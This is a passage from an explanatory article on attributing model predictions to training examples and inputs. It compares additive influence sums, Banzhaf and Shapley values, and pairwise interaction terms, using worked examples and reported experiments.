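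An additive sum can therefore predict the effects of some removals very well, even in a neural network. But the correlation pools many test photos and removals of very different sizes, so it can be high even if individual predictions are off by a lot. Ilyas and colleagues didn't expect their sums to be right for every subset. The weights are closest to the Banzhaf index, which also comes from fitting an additive game to coalitions that contain about half of the contributors on average. The weights are not Shapley values or removal effects.

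Another approach takes less computation and starts from the full dataset. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly less, and researchers usually add up these influences to predict the effect of removing a group. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the influences exactly for a given training run, then removed random sets of examples and repeated the run with everything else fixed. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on test items was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model. Earlier methods had reached only 0.25 for the image classifier, so most of their error on small removals must have come from estimating the influences badly rather than from adding them up.

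The predictions became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20%. Interactions between examples help explain this. If two examples can replace each other, removing one matters little as long as the other stays. When one is removed at random, the other is removed too about 1% of the time if 1% of the data is removed, but about 20% of the time if 20% is. Summing removal effects at the lemonade stand was likewise more accurate for small cuts in attendance than for large ones.

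### Removing examples that resemble each other

Random removals are an easy test for an additive prediction because they rarely take out a whole group of similar examples. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu et al. (2024) looked for the group whose removal would change a model's prediction most. They showed that adding up the effects of single removals can fail to find this group, even in linear regression.

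In one example, least squares fits a line through the origin to four points, two at $(x, y) = (2, 4)$ and two at $(1, 1)$.

| Removed | Slope of the line | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 | – |
| One of the identical points | 1.67 | −0.13 |
| Both identical points | 1.00 | −0.80 |

Removing both changes the slope six times as much as removing one, since the remaining copy otherwise holds the line in place. Hu and colleagues give the general formula. If $c$ identical points each have leverage $h$, a measure of how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself, removing all of them has

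$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $h$ is 4/10 and $c$ is 2, which gives 1.2/0.2 = 6. As $ch$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. They call this amplification. The opposite, cancellation, also occurs: removing two points can have less effect than removing one of them, even if each would push the prediction in the same direction when removed alone.

Synthetic lethality in genetics is an extreme form of amplification. Two genes are synthetically lethal if a cell survives the loss of either one but dies if it loses both. Removing either gene alone therefore has no effect on survival, so a list of single deletions would suggest that the cell needs neither.

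Hu and colleagues compared two ways of finding influential groups. One ranks all the examples once and removes those at the top. The other removes only the top example, then refits the model and ranks the rest again before removing the next. They tested both on data about concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, with models ranging from linear regression to a small neural network. Ranking again after each removal gave a larger average effect at every group size. This method can still fail, because the most influential single example need not belong to the most influential group. In the regression example, it would first remove a different point with a slightly larger effect on its own, and so would miss the two identical points when searching for the best pair.

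They also question the test that Ilyas and Engstrom later used, which measures how well summed scores correlate with the effects of random removals. A method may do well on this test because it fits the assumption that effects add up, yet do badly on the groups people care about, such as all the data from one source.

### When summed credit does better than summed losses

When training examples duplicate each other, their credit can predict the loss from removing the whole group better than their individual removal effects do. Suppose a training set contains several copies of an example, any one of which is enough for the model to get a test item right, and nothing else helps.

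| Copies | Summed removal effects | Summed Banzhaf indices | Summed Shapley values | Loss if all go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

Individual removal effects capture none of the loss from removing all the copies together, because each is measured with the other copies still present. The Banzhaf index also includes coalitions without the other copies, but there are few of these when there are ten copies. The copies' Shapley values always sum to the full loss here, because Shapley values satisfy efficiency and no other contributors matter.

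The weights in *Datamodels* could predict the effect of removing similar photos, perhaps partly because Ilyas and colleagues estimated them from models trained on half of the data, where a photo's near-duplicates were often missing. Influences start from the full dataset, where all the duplicates are present.

The summed credit of the copies equals the loss on removal only if all ten are removed. Five of them account for half of that credit, but removing only those five does not reduce the model's performance.

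### Adding the interactions between pairs

One can also keep the influences and add a term for each pair. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing a group $S$ as

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i, j \in S} b_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ordinary influence of example $i$ on the model's loss, which measures the model's error on test items. $b_{ij}$ describes how examples $i$ and $j$ interact, and is typically positive if both shift the model in similar directions. The second sum also pairs each example with itself. For $k$ nearly identical examples, the first sum grows in proportion to $k$ and the second in proportion to $k^2$, so the ordinary estimate gets worse as the group grows.

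In classification, the sign of $b_{ij}$ for two similar photos depends on whether their labels match. Two with the same label are substitutes, because they repeat much of the same information. If the labels differ, the photos are complements, because together they indicate where the boundary between the labels lies.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of datasets and models. They removed groups of similar examples and retrained each model from scratch. Rank correlations between the additive estimates and the measured effects ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the harder tasks. Including interactions between pairs gave the highest correlation in all six tests, with an improvement of up to 0.67. The additive estimate failed on some of these groups because it left out interactions that a fairly simple correction could capture.

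They then used both versions to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, each method picked 5% of about 270,000 examples. Four of the tasks appear below, with the average over all seven.

| Score after training on | GSM8K (school maths) | AQuA (algebra) | HellaSwag (common sense) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
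| A random selection | 46.75 | 24.65 | 56.46 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| The highest influences | 19.35 | 20.63 | 48.66 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| Influences with pair interactions | 52.69 | 30.94 | 63.43 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores was worse than choosing at random on most tasks, and far worse on school maths. A smaller experiment with images suggests this was because the examples with the highest influences came mostly from a few classes, so the training set included few examples from the others. With the pair term, the selection was about as varied as a random one.

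Interactions aren't the only thing that matters in choosing data, since on school maths a method that just selected examples resembling the task did better still, with 58.44. The individual scores were influences, not Shapley values, so the result is a reason for caution about adding up individual scores in general, but it doesn't show how Shapley values would have performed. Heo and colleagues also didn't measure what the language model would lose if particular groups were removed from its training data.

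### An input with no credit that decides the prediction

All these experiments used estimated scores, so some of the errors may come from the estimates. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, avoid this problem by using a model small enough for exact calculation. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the second input is. If the first is 0, the model outputs −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1.

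Suppose both inputs are 1, so the prediction is 1. All four combinations are equally likely when nothing is known.

| Inputs known | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First only | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first input raises the expected prediction by 0.25 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is zero. The second input raises the expected prediction by 0.5 if the first is unknown and doesn't change it if the first is known, so it gets all of the credit, 0.25.

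The removal effects have the opposite pattern. For someone who knows both inputs, forgetting the second leaves the expected prediction at 1, while forgetting the first raises it to 1.25. The two inputs have a joint surplus of −0.5, and half of that, −0.25, is each input's removal effect minus its credit.

Changing the first input alone raises the prediction to 1.5, and changing the second alone can't alter it, but an auditor who trusted the scores would conclude that only the second input matters here. The scores are exact, so more computing power wouldn't help. We can't infer from one constructed model how common such cases are, though the small decision tree for office occupancy has a similar near-cancellation.

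Létoffé and colleagues blame the table of worths, which uses expected predictions for the missing inputs, rather than the Shapley value, and they propose other tables. For instance, a set of inputs could be worth 1 if knowing it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first input is then worth 1 with or without the second, and the second adds nothing. This game is additive, so the first input gets all of the credit, and removing it reduces the worth from 1 to 0.
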